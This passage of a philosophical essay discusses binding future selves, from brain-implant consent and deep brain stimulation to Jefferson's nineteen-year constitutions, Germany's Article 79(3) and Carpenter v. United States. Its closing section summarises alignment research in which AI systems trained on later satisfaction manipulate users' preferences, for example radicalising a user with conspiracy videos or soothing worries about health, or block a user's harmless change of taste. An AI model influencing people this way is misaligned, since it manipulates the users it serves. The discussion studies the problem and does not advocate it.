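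Zhao and Lin extend the argument by distinguishing whether the participant's consent was valid when she signed from whether it still authorises removal after the device has become part of how she acts. They accept that she may have understood the form and given valid consent, but deny that this settles the second question. They argue that what she agreed to give up may have changed. The device was a piece of medical equipment when she signed, but by the end of the trial she may rely on it and experience it as part of herself. Their argument therefore doesn't rest only on the implant being a transformative experience, as childbirth and serious illness can also be. In an interview study by Kögel and colleagues, one user said that a robotic arm "became my arm" after two days of training.

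Zhao and Lin therefore want researchers to ask for consent again once the participant can use the device reliably, as the trial's end approaches, and whenever she asks to keep the device or have it removed. Leaving the study would no longer imply removal. If she has come to depend on the device, an independent panel would consider what she now prefers, whether keeping it is safe, and whether anyone can maintain it. By default, she would keep it if she wants it and the other two conditions are met. Zhao and Lin argue that institutions may currently favour removal. The Chinese province of Hubei lists a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive interface but has no corresponding arrangement for keeping one. The question now concerns ordinary patients as well as trial participants, because in March 2026 China approved an implant that helps paralysed people move their hands.

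A defender of the contract could reply that the woman signed because she expected to become attached. Zhao and Lin answer that nobody can fully appreciate the loss beforehand. That is probably true, but it becomes less persuasive as more people like Leggett describe what removal was like. Verbeek gives a better answer, which is that the defender needs a reason besides the expected change of mind to think the later preference is worse.

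Zhao and Lin's proposed procedure would not reliably find such a ground. It treats distress at the prospect of removal as a sign that the device has become part of the person, but a device that made people crave it would cause the same distress. Zhao and Lin do list psychological dependency among the risks of keeping an implant. The panel would also check the woman's capacity and make sure nobody had put undue pressure on her, but they don't explain how the panel should decide whether the device itself had put undue pressure on her.

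### Whether the cause of a change can discredit it

Patient R would not have gained her new confidence without the device. But the device changed her by giving her information through lights and sounds, and she then learned from experience that she could bake and take a bath safely. A dog that smelled seizures coming could have changed her in much the same way. Whether her confidence was justified does not depend on the electrodes being inside her skull.

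The Parkinson's patient's stimulator acted more directly. It lifted his mood without giving him any reason to feel better, so it bypassed his judgment. It also damaged his judgment, as his debts showed. These are separate effects. If stimulation restores a severely depressed woman's interest in her children, it has bypassed her judgment too, but hardly anyone would call her corrupted. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* therefore looks for particular kinds of damage, above all to impulse control. It cites a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation.

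Leentjens and colleagues (2017) suggest asking whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. They argue that a change in values or self-image is not wrong in itself, since divorce and bereavement can cause one too. This test works badly for mania, which can feel very liberating. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who could move far better after the operation. They complained of no side effects and were unaware that their mood had changed, but their families reported harmful behaviour. Even Patient R said that with the device "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues read as a distorted view of her abilities. The patient's own report is necessary evidence, but someone who knew the patient before the operation should be heard as well.

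Damage to judgment is therefore a better sign of corruption than a mechanical cause, but it does not cover every case. A violinist's stimulator might leave her memory, reasoning and self-control intact but end her interest in music. She knows that the current did it and says she doesn't mind. In Sergeant's example, Carl loses his fear of dementia in a car crash, and his doctor should still respect what he decides afterwards, so an accidental cause can't be enough to overrule the violinist. Yet her indifference isn't a response to anything about music, and if the technician had chosen a slightly lower setting, she might still be practising every day.

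Her doctors can switch the stimulator off for a while. If she still doesn't miss the violin, what caused her to lose interest no longer matters much. If she wants it back whenever the stimulator is off but not when it is on, she may be competent both times, and a test of capacity can't settle which preference to follow. Before choosing between them, her doctors should look for a setting that treats her illness without taking away her interest in music. Doctors would have learned much less from switching off Patient R's device, because she would still have remembered three years of living without fear.

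In a case like Patient R's, a more useful question is whether she would have become attached to the device even if it had not helped her. Patient 3 had the same implant and hated it, and among the six people interviewed, attitudes to the device broadly followed how much it had helped. Six volunteers are too few to prove anything, but this pattern is better evidence than Patient R's sincerity, because someone manipulated by a device would be sincere too. The evidence would point the other way if a company charged by the month and adjusted its implants to make users reluctant to give them up. Users might then want to keep a device that did nothing for them, and still pass every test of decision-making capacity.

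Participants could make this easier to judge by writing down, before the operation, what they hope the device will do for them. Someone like Leggett might have written that she wanted to go to the supermarket alone. If she can do that three years later, her wish to keep the implant rests on a benefit she valued before the operation. If she has gained nothing on her list and still can't bear to lose the device, the panel has reason to look more closely at what the device has done to her. She may, however, have found a benefit she could not have foreseen.

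## Constitutions that bind later generations

A woman who joins an implant trial and later refuses to return the device has at least signed the form herself, but nobody alive today voted for the United States Constitution. It took effect in 1789 and still determines how Americans choose a president and which laws Congress may pass. It has this power because of *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. A constitution applies from the day it takes effect, without a crisis to trigger it, and governs every later law. Courts usually interpret it. Americans began arguing in 1789 about when theirs should yield.

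### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister to revolutionary France, wrote to James Madison, who was helping to put the new American constitution into effect. In the letter, published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another.

Jefferson started from the claim that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields but may not use it up. When a man dies, his land goes back to society, and his son inherits it together with his debts only if the law of that society says so. But when a whole generation dies, there is no larger society to make such a law for it and its successors. Jefferson concluded that one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another.

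Jefferson then worked out how long a generation's decisions should last. If everyone came of age together at 21 and died together at 55, they could bind themselves for 34 years at 21, but for only one year at 54. Because real generations overlap, he looked for the point at which most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. He took the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a country where that many people are born every year and die at those ages. Half of the adults alive there at any time would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. With modern lifespans, the same method would give roughly 30 years.

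Jefferson first applied the result to public debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa, paying no interest for nineteen years, and promising 12⅝ per cent of the original loan every year forever after that. This is what annual interest at 5 per cent comes to once nineteen years of unpaid interest have been added to the debt. The borrowers would spend the money on food and drink, and their children would have to pay the interest. He argued that constitutions and laws should lapse after the same period, and that enforcing them any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

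Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws gave the living much less control than it seemed to, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representatives are unequally chosen, factions capture public bodies, and bribery corrupts them. These obstacles all protect an old law that stays in force until it is repealed, but if the law has an expiry date, they hinder anyone who wants to keep it.

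Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that he doubted a government revised so often would keep the respect that age gives even to good institutions. He thought each expiry date would create factions, and that the country might be left with no government if it failed to agree on a new one in time. If ordinary laws lapsed too, he thought, so would most property rights, and people would stop investing as the date approached.

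He also argued that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state. The dead drained the fields and built the harbours, and sometimes borrowed to fight off an invasion, which also benefited their grandchildren. The living therefore owe something in return, provided that the burdens they inherit do not exceed the benefits. This resembles Pettigrew's argument that Blandine owes something to the past self who did her schoolwork. The argument works well for a war loan, but it is less clear why someone who inherits a harbour should also adopt the builder's opinions on religion or punishment.

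Madison's best point is about people who come of age the day after a vote. Jefferson's rule would bind them to the result for nineteen years, though they took no part in it. Avoiding this would require every new adult to consent to every law, so Madison thought we must infer consent from the absence of open dissent. That may be unavoidable in practice, but silence is poor evidence of agreement, especially where protest is dangerous or, as in the persuaded country, no longer occurs to anybody.

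Jefferson never gave up the principle that one generation cannot bind another. In 1824, he wrote to the English reformer John Cartwright that the dead are "not even things", because the matter of their bodies is now part of other animals and plants. He concluded that a new majority may change whatever it likes except the inherent and inalienable rights of man. He did not explain who decides what these rights are.

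### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in the conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, report that national constitutions since 1789 have a predicted life expectancy of nineteen years, the same as Jefferson's number.

The nineteen-year figure is the output of a statistical model, though writers often repeat it as if it were the average lifespan of past constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a 2007 paper by the same three researchers, counted 792 constitutional systems, of which 192 were still in force. The model allows for the fact that nobody knows how long those will last. Simple averages are lower. Another version of the paper gives a mean of seventeen years, and Boston Review quotes Ginsburg as giving a median of eight. The publisher's page for the book says that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but this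 is probably a misprint, since another description of the book gives nineteen.

The model's results are also not fully consistent. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) estimates that a constitution's yearly risk of death peaks at about 27 in 1,000, around age fifteen. If the risk never rose above that, about 60% of constitutions would still be in force after nineteen years, not half. The exact figure of nineteen years therefore deserves less confidence than its fame suggests.

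The average lifespan of constitutions also differs widely between regions. *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Jones, 2025) reports observed averages of 43 years for Western Europe and North America, 52 for Oceania, and 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean. The French constitution of 1791, drafted soon after Jefferson's letter, lasted little more than a year.

The match with Jefferson's number is a coincidence. He based his on the deaths of voters, while Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to wars, crises and presidents who want more power than the text allows. If constitutions ended because their makers were gone, the risk should rise after two decades, but it falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. Constitutions that survive their first generation seem to become more secure, even though the people then living under them never agreed to them.

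### Limits that help a majority govern itself

Why should later generations accept a constitution that binds them? *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* (Holmes, 1988) opens with a version of this question from the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, who asked why a nation that rests its laws on consent would commit itself to an agreement deliberately made hard to change.

Stephen Holmes argues that some limits make self-government possible. Suppose three hundred people inherit an island and want to run it by majority vote. Before they can decide anything, they need to know who may vote, who puts proposals forward and what counts as a majority. If the losers can reopen these questions after every vote, no vote settles anything. By fixing the rules in advance, the founders make it possible for their successors to act together. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which restricts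 how speakers use words but also lets them say something. In *Passions and Constraint* he goes further, arguing that a limited government can be more powerful than an unlimited one.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). According to Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Waldron accepts that a group has to settle on a procedure but denies that doing so is precommitment. Ulysses ruled out a particular act, swimming ashore, whereas majority rule doesn't rule out any decision. Holmes's argument therefore supports regular elections and voting rights, and probably free speech, but a ban on the death penalty or on an official church needs some other defence.

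Elster once came close to saying that societies should use constitutions to bind themselves, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. The comparison is old. Elster quotes Spinoza, who described kings telling their judges to disregard any later royal command that broke the law. A judge who refused such a command was still obeying the king, much as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied.

In Spinoza's example, the same king gives both orders, so he is binding himself. By 2000, Elster had decided that constitutions mostly bind other people. He was influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and noted that even Ulysses bound others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. A party that expects to lose the next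 election has a strong reason to entrench its policies first. Elster also observed that a person usually has some part that plans ahead and can claim to speak for the whole, whereas a society has "neither an ego nor an id", only groups, none of which is its better self.

One defence, from Ronald Dworkin, is that members of a political community can regard its acts as their own even if they voted against them, just as a player who never left the bench shares in the team's defeat. If the American people is one body that lasts for centuries, it bound itself in 1789. Waldron thinks this stretches the idea of a self too far. The idea of a lasting people also gives no reason to prefer an earlier decision to a later one, because citizens who share in what their people once decided share equally in what it decides now.

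### Waldron's two objections

Waldron's first objection is that people disagree in good faith and always have. Ulysses gave his orders while sober and took them back while bewitched, but the Americans of 1788 were divided from the start. New York ratified the constitution by 30 votes to 27, and women and enslaved people had no say. When a later majority disagrees with such a document, opinions have shifted within a divided population, and we are not entitled to call the earlier majority the nation's true voice. Waldron concedes that legislatures sometimes panic, but he thinks a compulsory delay would let the panic pass and leave the final decision with the majority.

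His second objection is that a constitutional constraint, unlike a rope, depends on someone's judgment. The crew had one precise instruction, but a constitutional court must decide what phrases such as "equal protection" mean for a law the drafters never imagined. The drafters have therefore left the decision to nine judges rather than binding their successors to one they made themselves.

Kis accepts both differences between Ulysses and a society but denies that they settle the matter. His reply to the first relies on the claim that some procedures are better than others at reaching correct decisions, even when everyone using them is calm and well-meaning. To show how, he examines a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. According to the theorem, if each voter independently has a slightly better than even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the larger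 the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

Kis points out that the theorem assumes voters stay equally well informed as the group grows. They probably don't, because one vote in an electorate of millions almost never changes the result, so it is reasonable for people to spend their time on other things. Random errors would tend to cancel out, but uninformed voters often err in the same direction, as when taxpayers underestimate what public services cost because they never see the full bill. If a shared bias lowers each voter's chance of being right from 51% to 49%, larger majorities become less likely to be right, and the majority in a group of 10,001 is right only about 2% of the time.

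The persuaded country is in this situation, which gives a society a reason to set up decision procedures that do not rely on current opinion. Kis uses the argument to defend parliaments over direct popular votes, since members have the time, staff and motive to inform themselves. He hopes to extend it to courts. Judges have time to study a question, but they grew up in the same society as everyone else and may share its biases, which expertise does not remove.

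Kis replies that the rope objection would also count against government by parliament, which Waldron regards as self-government, since members of parliament also use their own judgment and take no binding instructions from voters. This reply is strong but limited, because voters can dismiss a member of parliament at the next election but cannot remove a judge for reading the constitution badly. Christopher Eisgruber, in a comment on Waldron also called *Democracy and Disagreement*, makes the broader complaint that Waldron underestimates how institutionally complex self-government is. A people that governs itself through elections, juries and agencies may also do so through courts.

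Elster also came to doubt whether constitutions can bind anyone, since a text cannot enforce itself. Madison had called written limits on government "parchment barriers". Elkins and colleagues explain how they can still work. Many citizens would protest a postponed election if they expected others to join them, but a lone protester just gets arrested. If the constitution requires an election every four years, everyone can see that a president who postpones one has broken the rule, and everyone knows that others can see it too. This helps citizens act together, and a president who expects them to do so may not try. It works only while enough people still care about the rule, and it fails if the whole population has come to like the president's plan.

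### Germany's unamendable clause

The drafters of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 had watched the Weimar constitution of 1919 fail in this way. It let two-thirds majorities in parliament amend it, and most lawyers saw no limit to what such a majority could change. In March 1933, with Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Reichstag used that majority to pass the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution.

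Germany's Basic Law can be amended by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making federal laws, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, establishes the people as the source of all public authority, and binds government to the law. Articles 2 to 19 are not listed, so free speech and religious freedom are protected from amendment only as far as dignity or democracy requires them. Article 79(3) does not list itself among the protected provisions, but German lawyers generally hold that parliament could not get around it by repealing it first.

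The Federal Constitutional Court has read the clause narrowly when judging amendments. In 1968, parliament amended the article on private communications so that the authorities could tap people's telephones without ever telling them, and a body appointed by parliament could review the tapping instead of a court. The court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three. The majority held that the clause forbids abandoning the protected principles but lets parliament, for good reason, modify how they apply. The dissenters replied that it must also protect the principles from slow decay.

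In 2004, the court upheld an amendment that let police bug private homes but struck down much of the law that put it into practice, holding that officers must stop listening when a conversation enters the core of private life. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the amendment as well. They observed that people seemed to have got used to the idea that the state may use new surveillance technology without limit, and took this as a reason to read the clause more strictly. Their dissent comes closer than any other passage in the case law to the problem of the persuaded country, because they noticed that public opinion had shifted, were suspicious of what had caused the shift, and relied on the older text to resist it.

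The court interpreted the clause more broadly in its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. It held that parliament cannot merge Germany into a European federal state, even by amending the constitution. Only the German people could do that, by adopting a new constitution to replace the Basic Law under Article 146.

The clause's drafters were in a similar position to the teacher with bipolar disorder, who writes her directive after an episode, when she knows how it began. They knew that the last collapse had come through an amendment that looked lawful, so they blocked that route. Anyone who wants to abolish German democracy now has to break the constitution openly.

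The Germans who drafted the Basic Law in 1949 were not clearly the same Germans who had supported Nazism. Several of them had lost their jobs or gone to prison under the Nazis, and the occupying powers had told them to produce a democratic and federal constitution. State parliaments approved it without a referendum. When the American authorities surveyed Germans in 1947, about half of those questioned said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. A minority that rejected Nazism was therefore binding a majority that had not yet fully done so, which is closer to binding others, as in Seip's remark, than to binding oneself, as Ulysses did. Even so, waiting for the majority to change its views seems a worse choice.

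Later German approval doesn't settle whether the framers of the Basic Law were right to protect some principles from amendment, because German schools have taught the law's values for over seventy years. A better argument compares the results with what followed the Nazi takeover in 1933, which almost anyone would condemn, with or without a German upbringing. That comparison supports protecting dignity and democracy, but it gives much weaker support for protecting the division into states, which Article 79(3) protects just as firmly.

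### Reading an old text about a mobile phone

Even if a text can't be amended, its effect can change when readers interpret it differently. American lawyers disagree about whether judges should follow the constitution's *original meaning* (what its words meant to the public when adopted), its *original intent* (what the drafters were trying to achieve), or an *evolving reading* (which applies its principles in light of present understanding).

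The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. In 2011, the FBI obtained 127 days of location records for robbery suspect Timothy Carpenter from his phone companies, without the kind of warrant a house search requires. The records showed where his phone had been at nearly 13,000 moments. The Supreme Court ruled on the case, *Carpenter v. United States*, in 2018.

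Justice Clarence Thomas relied on original meaning. He argued that the Fourth Amendment protects people in *their* papers, and that these records belonged to the companies, so Carpenter had no claim. Justice Neil Gorsuch also started from the historical text, but suggested that a person might still own data that someone else holds for him, as he owns a coat left in a cloakroom. He dissented only because Carpenter's lawyers had not properly raised this argument. Better evidence of how people used words in 1791, perhaps including evidence from language models trained on founding-era text, could not settle the disagreement, because the question of who owns a phone's location history did not arise then.

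A judge who follows original intent would ask what the drafters feared. They had seen British officers use general warrants to search any house they liked, without suspecting anyone in particular. Phone records of everyone's movements, kept in case the police want them, look like a general warrant on a vast scale. But the drafters also let constables follow a suspect and question whoever had seen him. The answer depends on which of these practices the phone records resemble more, and because the drafters can't be asked, judges have to make that comparison themselves.

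The majority, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that people can reasonably expect that no one will compile months of their movements, and that the police generally need a warrant. Roberts claimed to be preserving the degree of privacy that existed in 1791, when following someone for 127 days would have taken a team of men. Defenders of evolving readings usually present them this way. According to Boston Review, fidelity to the constitution means reading its words in light of the principles they express. A critic in a Cato Institute publication objects that judges who want a living constitution end up treating the text as entirely secondary.

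Both sides of the debate over whether a constitution should bind later generations cite the founders. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, people often quote Jefferson's letter to support a living constitution, and the legal scholar Ilan Wurman answers them with Madison's argument that the living owe a debt for the improvements the dead made.

In the persuaded country, a court that asked what privacy people reasonably expect would find that they expect none, because the advisers had taught them not to, so an evolving reading would bring the corruption into the constitution. Original meaning would resist better where the old text is clear, as it is about sealed letters. It would fail at the first new technology, because judges who had grown up with the advisers would decide whether a conversation with one counts as "papers".

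Old texts can also be corrupt. Dorf (2026), in *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*, mentions a Supreme Court argument over whether a Louisiana law from the Black Codes, which states passed to control freed slaves, could count as part of the tradition that justifies gun regulation today. Dorf, a critic of originalism, argues that history so often leaves contested questions open that judges use it to disguise their own values. His title refers to the document that guides Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic prefers broad principles because mechanical rules generalise badly to new situations, and Dorf thinks this is also a reason not to turn a constitution's broad phrases into fixed historical rules. It is, but broad principles rely on the judgment of later readers, which can be corrupt too.

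### Ways for a constitution to yield

Constitutions usually let later generations change them through amendment. Amending the US Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions with flexible amendment procedures last longer, because leaders who can change the text have less reason to replace it. Amendment also preserves more of the original than replacement does. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, a constitution amended in a given year correlates at 0.98 with its version before those amendments, while a new constitution correlates at only 0.53 with the one it replaced. When amendment is too hard, judges may reinterpret the text, as American judges did in the 1930s, or a president may replace it. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments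 past their legislatures, so they oversaw new constitutions that gave presidents longer terms.

Making a constitution easy to amend is also risky. International IDEA's *A Year in Constitution-Building* reports that anti-democratic actors drove the overwhelming majority of constitutional amendments adopted in 2025, for example to concentrate power in the executive. Elster observed that if framers add enough exits to stop a constitution from becoming a suicide pact, it may no longer work as suicide prevention.

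Jefferson's solution is a *sunset clause*, under which a law lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This stops one generation from binding the next indefinitely, but it doesn't protect against a corrupted value change, because renewal depends on what people think on that date. In the persuaded country, the privacy laws would have lapsed without parliament having to debate them. New York uses a milder version. Every twenty years, its voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, which stays in force if they say no. In 2017, about five in six said no. This vote obtains the express consent that Madison thought impracticable, at least from those who vote, and avoids the gap between governments that he warned about.

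If a constitution makes a clause unamendable, later generations cannot lawfully amend it, even if the values behind it were wrong. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to interfere with slavery in the states, but the Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. A ban on amendment can also lead a country to replace the constitution that the ban was meant to preserve. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned all amendment until 1838, and the country adopted a new constitution in 1831.

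The law of charities has a more selective rule called *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible". If a charitable gift's purpose has become impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect the money to something close to it. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery was illegal by the time the courts dealt with his will, and in 1867 they sent the money to schools for freed people. Courts are less willing to act just because a better use has appeared. Beryl Buck left her fortune to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. When the fortune grew many times over, the trustees asked to spend some of it in poorer places nearby. A court refused in 1986 because her purpose could still be carried out. In the persuaded country, the same rule would extend a law on sealed letters to electronic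 messages once nobody wrote letters, but it would not let judges drop the law because citizens had come to think privacy selfish. Judges could still drop it by ruling that a law to protect privacy has no purpose left in a country where nobody wants privacy.

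## An AI that serves the preferences a person started with

Unlike judges, whose values may shift along with everyone else's, an AI system could in principle keep applying the values people held when it first learned them. But it can also change what people want, so it matters whether it serves the preferences a user started with or the ones that user has after talking to it for a year.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Her first request is an ordinary Ulysses contract, which the assistant is supposed to enforce. But if the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her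 worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the AI observes the state of the world and chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and a *reward function* scores the result. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

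Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their paper is an early formal statement of the problem. It defines a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge things.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action.
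- R(θ; s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

Because T covers θ as well as s, the AI's actions can change the person who does the scoring. Two versions of the same person may score an action differently, and nothing in the definition settles which score counts. The designer has to settle it by choosing an objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, including these three, for an interaction of h steps numbered from 0 to h − 1:

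| Whose preferences count | What the AI maximises (in expectation) |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) |
| The person at each moment | Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) |
| The person at the end | Σ R(θₕ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) |

The initial-preference objective uses the person's first reward function as a snapshot of their values. This snapshot governs everything the AI does for that person from the first step. The AI interprets the snapshot, and no rule lets it give way to the person's later judgment.

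Developers often choose among these objectives without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to serving the preferences a person has at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to serving the preferences a person ends up with, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

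### One set of numbers, two stories

Bob's assistant can leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he has his original outlook at the next step. The two versions of Bob score the assistant's actions as follows:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

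Suppose that Bob begins with his original outlook and the interaction lasts three steps. The totals are then:

| Whose preferences count | Always leave him alone | Always show them | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 | Show them |

Switching between the two actions does no better under any of these objectives. Original Bob hates the first conspiracy video, but if the AI serves the preferences Bob has at each moment, his later enthusiasm soon makes up for it. Over two steps, leaving him alone would score 20 and showing him the videos would score 0. A short planning horizon would therefore protect Bob, but it would not protect everyone, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and erodes the user's trust later,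 so a system that looks only one step ahead will show it.

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has some energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Under the initial-preference objective, the AI leaves Diana on the couch. Under the other two, it nudges her into exercising.

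Many people would want the assistant to side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, although Diana may have good reason to want some peace. No objective based only on the model's structure can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. The nobleman who fears losing his socialism and the landlord who fears going soft posed the same problem. A designer could add information about how each change happened, but would then have to decide which ways of changing people are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that developers need to understand why someone's moral preferences changed before deciding whether an AI should follow the change.

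Another problem with serving the person at each moment is that it adds up scores from different selves as if they were on one scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But over three steps, an AI that influences the person twice and then stops gets a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. An AI that maximizes the total therefore changes the person against the wishes of both selves, because the changed self gives both options higher scores.

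### What the initial preferences protect, and what they block

An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please. If he became an enthusiast who gave every video 100, his new scores would not add to the AI's total. This is the strongest argument for using a snapshot. In the persuaded country, advisers with this objective would have had no reason to make privacy look selfish so that citizens would be happier without it.

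The protection covers only influence that the AI uses to obtain better scores. The AI may still change someone's preferences as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

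The assistant may also take its snapshot of a person's preferences at a bad time. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep supplying him with theories. If he loses interest, it will try to revive it. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, since by then he may ask for more theories.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences may resist even a harmless change in them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who cares about the score and about which job they do. At first the player likes delivering finished soups and has no interest in putting onions in the pot. But doing a job makes the player enjoy it more, and adding a single onion would move their tastes halfway towards onions. While walking back across the kitchen, the player notices that dropping an onion in the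 pot would raise the score with almost no extra effort. A robot that serves the initial preferences has a reason to block the way, because a player who came to like onions would deliver fewer soups. Blocking the player would prevent the ordinary kind of experience through which people find out what they like. The researchers reasoned through this case but did not run it.

Assistants can also hold people to old preferences by accident. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models on six-month conversation histories of simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The models chose among five replies, and when a preference had changed, one reply matched the old preference. All 25 models chose that outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes had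 been spread evenly across the wrong replies, and the best model answered only 52.8% of all the questions correctly. The researchers had deliberately kept difficult questions, so everyday performance may be better. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. A user can therefore correct much of this failure by stating the change, but doing so would make no difference to an AI with the initial-preference objective.

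Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before and after the experience. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may have had causes other than the experience, but an assistant that never updated its record of preferences would soon be out of date for many users.

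### What unanimity costs

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule meant to avoid choosing between selves. The AI may follow a policy π only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU(θ; π) ≥ EU(θ; π₀) for every θ in Θ

Here EU is the expected total score and π₀ is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rule is called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

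The rule does permit some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

For Bob and Diana, the rule recommends doing nothing. Original Bob scores three steps of inaction at 30 in total, and a single conspiracy video would reduce that total to −80, so he vetoes even one. Tired Diana also vetoes a single nudge. Energetic Diana would score three nudges at 300 and three steps of inaction at −300, but no gain to her, however large, can outweigh tired Diana's objection.

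A rule that requires the consent of every possible self also gives corrupted selves a veto. Suppose Bob would come across the conspiracy theories anyway, and his assistant could filter them out. Original Bob would be grateful, but the conspiracy theorist he might become would object, so the rule would forbid the filter. The rule therefore stops the AI from manipulating Bob, but also from protecting him against manipulation by other people.

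Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit only inaction. They suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its developers should ask whether to build it at all. That suggestion is reasonable for a new product but less helpful for an assistant that people already rely on, because withdrawing the assistant would also change their lives.

### What later work has added

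Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model in *Constructive Alignment*. They consider the unanimity rule so cautious that it is nearly trivial, and they think the aim should be to govern influence rather than avoid it. Their version separates a person's beliefs from their preferences, and divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints. It must not set these layers against each other too much, and the person must broadly endorse the result at the end. It must not move preferences too far or too fast from some baseline, or make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

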